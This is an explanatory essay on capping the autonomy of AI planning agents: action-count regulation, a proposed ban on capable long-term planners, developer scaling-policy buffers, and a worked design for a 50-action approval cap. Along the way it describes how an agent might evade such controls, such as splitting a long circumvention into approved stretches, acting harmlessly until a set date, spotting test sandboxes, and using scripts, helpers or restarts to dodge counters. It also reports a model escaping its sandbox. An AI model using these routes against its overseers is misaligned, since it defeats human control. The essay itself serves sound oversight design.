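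Critics of this idea argue that a system that imitates the group well enough to be useful would also reproduce whatever is dangerous about far-sighted planning, while a poor imitation couldn't do the job. Hubinger proposes imitating only a process that would not deceive anyone. The imitation would be useful because running the process itself would be too slow. Yudkowsky replied that the imitations would be imperfect, and deadly if they did vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this is a good objection to simple imitation, but he wants a system that is actually trying to imitate the safe process, and similar behavior in training doesn't guarantee that it is.

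Part of the disagreement arises because "short-sighted" can mean either a cap on how far the planner looks ahead or an objective that covers only the near term. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the cap, because a far-reaching plan requires someone to think far ahead, and if the planner can't, people or other systems have to. The argument is weaker against a short objective, because a system can reason about next year even if its objective doesn't depend on what happens then. Whether such a system is enough for safety research depends mostly on whether people can tell good research from research that only looks good.

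## Setting and enforcing a limit

Even if a limit allows enough useful work, someone has to count what the planner does and stop it in time. If the limit is a law, a regulator also has to be able to check compliance. One published proposal would regulate AI agents by counting their actions, and another would forbid the most capable long-term planners.

### Counting actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that the law should limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its job would have to consult a person and could continue only under careful supervision.

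The proposal assumes that developers have already excluded any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so the remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. Agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. If each increase of one action took a week of observation, raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 actions would take about 18 years. A regulator could instead allow increases of 10 percent, which would require only 32 reviews. Osogami accepts that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says that this is the intention.

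The simplest way to measure a sequence is to count every action. Osogami suggests it may make more sense to count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software or dealings with people, and to leave out internal reasoning. Developers would submit a proposed definition to the regulator, along with the list of permitted actions, the limit they want and their evidence that shorter sequences are safe. When several agents work on one job, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

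Existing rules mostly use the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

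Osogami thinks this works reasonably well for models of similar design, but it ignores the computation an agent uses while planning. Limiting that computation would be difficult because many people can run the same agent in parallel, agents can store results and reuse them later, and an agent can learn to do in one step what used to take a long search. An agent's actions are easier to observe than its computation, and the agent can record them itself.

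The proposed cap limits the actions a planner takes, not how far it looks ahead or how many plans it compares. A planner could work out a 200-action way around a safeguard and carry it out in four stretches of 50, if a person approved each continuation. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on what that person notices.

The evidence behind each increase is also weaker than it looks. If the camera robot needs eleven moves to get two blocks past its camera, every sequence of ten moves is harmless. The regulator would see good results with ten moves and allow eleven, which would let the robot get the blocks past. Osogami's formal definition rules this out, because it counts a ten-move sequence as very low risk only if every sequence one move longer is acceptable too. But a developer who has seen only ten-move runs can't tell whether the eleven-move sequences are acceptable.

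The number of possible sequences makes this worse. With ten options per step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 actions, so the evidence always covers only a tiny sample of them. Osogami also wants the evidence to hold for any normal starting situation, since nobody can observe the full state of the real world. A block left in the robot's bottom row shows how much the starting situation can matter.

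The paper leaves open which actions should count and how to make sure agents stop at the limit. It also has no solution for agents that happen to help each other without communicating. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, raises a more general objection to such rules. It warns that requiring people to approve every action would slow down work without necessarily making it safer, and recommends asking whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. A cap of 50 actions is much less demanding than approval of every action, but the same question applies.

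### A ban on capable long-term planners

In April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a stricter proposal in a *Science* paper titled *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argued that long-term planning agents (LTPAs) have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. They concluded that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

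The argument for a ban is that capable agents are difficult to test. A test that gives such an agent a real opportunity to take control could cause irreversible harm. A test in a sealed environment is safer, but if the agent recognizes that environment, it has a reason to behave well until it is outside it. Passing the test would then be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in use.

Recent experience partly supports this. OpenAI's safety tests did not reveal that its long-running model would escape its sandbox, though the company later used the incident to build new tests. For agents that don't hide what they are doing, developers can evidently revise tests to detect behavior that earlier ones missed. The argument for a ban concerns agents capable enough to hide their behavior, and regulators would have to identify those agents without relying on the tests.

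The proposal would therefore treat a system as dangerously capable if its training used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. As Osogami points out, Cohen's group doesn't say how much is enough, and training compute is the only specific criterion it suggests. A threshold on training compute could miss an agent that gets most of its planning ability from computation during use. It would also go out of date as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

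Osogami still agrees that such agents should never be built. The objection to testing also applies to Osogami's own proposal, since its limits rise when agents behave well over shorter sequences. The paper describes an agent that acts harmlessly until a predetermined date, which would pass every review before then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping AI development in general infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban on one kind of agent is much narrower, but it would face the same problem if some countries didn't adopt it. Amodei wants laws that slow development rather than stop it, including "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic sells AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in which limits become law.

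### Buffers between tests

Developers have a similar problem when they write their own rules. They can't test a model continuously, so it might acquire a dangerous capability between tests. A safety buffer is meant to prevent this by setting the warning threshold below the dangerous level.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as additional computation, and required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase. If the buffer was accurate, a model that had just passed a test could grow fourfold before the next one and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger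 level.

How long this lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to use up the sixfold buffer | Time left after a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 10 months | 2 months |
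| 81-fold | 5 months | 1 month |

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. The company kept the fourfold interval but changed another trigger for testing from three to six months of post-training improvements, because testing every three months had left too little time to develop better tests. Instead of relying on a fixed buffer, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The May 2025 version still allowed deployment on the existing protections if capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without specifying a numerical distance.

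Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no numerical buffer either. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

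The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research gives some advance warning. Anthropic considers it met if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing the decision on expectations about future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, a document published with Anthropic's newest model had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

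Outside reviewers were less sure that the company had noticed in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, and if reviewers with that much information can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a buffer measured from that threshold can't be very exact.

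On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A developer could also set a buffer for planning itself, for example by adding safeguards once a system's task time horizon reaches a sixth of the working time needed for the easiest known circumvention. With horizons doubling every four months, this would give about ten months' notice, unless a quicker circumvention exists that nobody has found.

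### Caps on turns, time and spending

Agent products already have numerical caps, but most control costs or stop software stuck in a loop. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ended a run after ten turns by default. Developers could change the number, and each new run restarted the count. Anthropic's subscriptions had usage limits that reset every five hours, along with a weekly limit. Spending caps typically reset every month, and running-time caps end with the session.

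Such resets are sensible when the purpose is to share computing power or avoid a large bill. They are a serious weakness for safety, because an agent with saved notes can carry on where it left off. A cost cap also does not depend on what the agent has been doing, so it may interrupt a harmless job and let through a circumvention that costs little.

Safety rules more often require human oversight than set a numerical limit. The Hindustan Times article *AI has feelings?* describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in November 2026. In high-risk health, legal and financial uses, a person must be able to review and change the AI's recommendations. When agents act autonomously, a qualified person must watch their actions and stop them if necessary. Neither requirement limits how many actions an agent may take.

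### Fifty actions between approvals

Suppose a company allows its software agent at most 50 actions between human approvals and asks it to fix a fault in the billing program. The agent reads 30 files, runs the tests 12 times, edits 15 files and sends two messages to customers. Whether it reaches the limit depends on what counts as an action.

| What counts | Actions |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent does with a tool | 59 |
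| Everything except reading | 29 |
| Edits and messages | 17 |
| Messages to customers | 2 |

Only the first definition makes the agent stop before it has finished. The others are more convenient, but not counting reading toward the limit would be risky, since reading a file that contains a password may be the decisive step in getting around a safeguard. It is safer to count every use of a tool and exempt only the agent's own reasoning.

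Scripts make actions harder to count. An agent can write a short program that deletes 10,000 files and run it with one command. If that counts as one action, the cap limits very little. The company could instead count each file changed, message sent or network connection opened, whichever program does it. But then a harmless script that renames something in 400 files would have to stop for approval seven times. A reasonable compromise is to count a script as one action if a person has read it beforehand and it can't fetch new instructions while running. Otherwise, the company would count each of the script's effects.

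The same counter has to cover any helpers the agent starts, or ten helpers could take 500 actions between them. It also has to cover programs the agent leaves running or schedules for later. These must stop when the count reaches 50, just as the agent does.

A restart should not reset the count. If the count returned to zero after every crash, ten runs of 49 actions each would add up to 490 actions that nobody had approved. The count should cover the whole job, not just one session, and only a person's approval should reset it. A refusal should not give the agent another 50 actions, because the agent could use them to try a slightly different version of the rejected plan. The person can allow the agent a few actions to undo what it has done.

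The company should keep the counter where the agent can't change it, and have the sandbox refuse the 51st action. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, with the limit written into its objective. That would remove the agent's reason to continue, provided training produced that objective. If it didn't, the counter would be another safeguard the agent could get around. The agent should also be able to ask for approval early, say after 40 actions, so it doesn't have to stop halfway through a database change.

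The cap will not prevent circumventions that take 50 actions or fewer. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, therefore need separate approval beforehand. For other actions, the cap only ensures that a person looks at the work fairly soon.

Approval helps only if the approver sees enough of the job. A list of the last 50 commands is not enough, because a longer plan can look harmless in each stretch. The approver needs a record of the whole job, including what has changed since it began, which permissions the agent has gained, which programs are still running, and which of its attempts the safeguards blocked. The sandbox should produce this record, since a summary written by the agent could leave out the important part. The approver also needs to know what the agent intends to do next.

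At ten seconds per action, a person needs more than eight minutes to check 50 actions and nearly three hours to check 1,000. An agent that acts once a second would finish those 1,000 actions in 17 minutes. The company will be tempted to let people approve actions without reading them, and then the cap only adds a click every 50 actions. The company could have another AI system flag suspicious actions for review, but then the approver would see only what that system flags.
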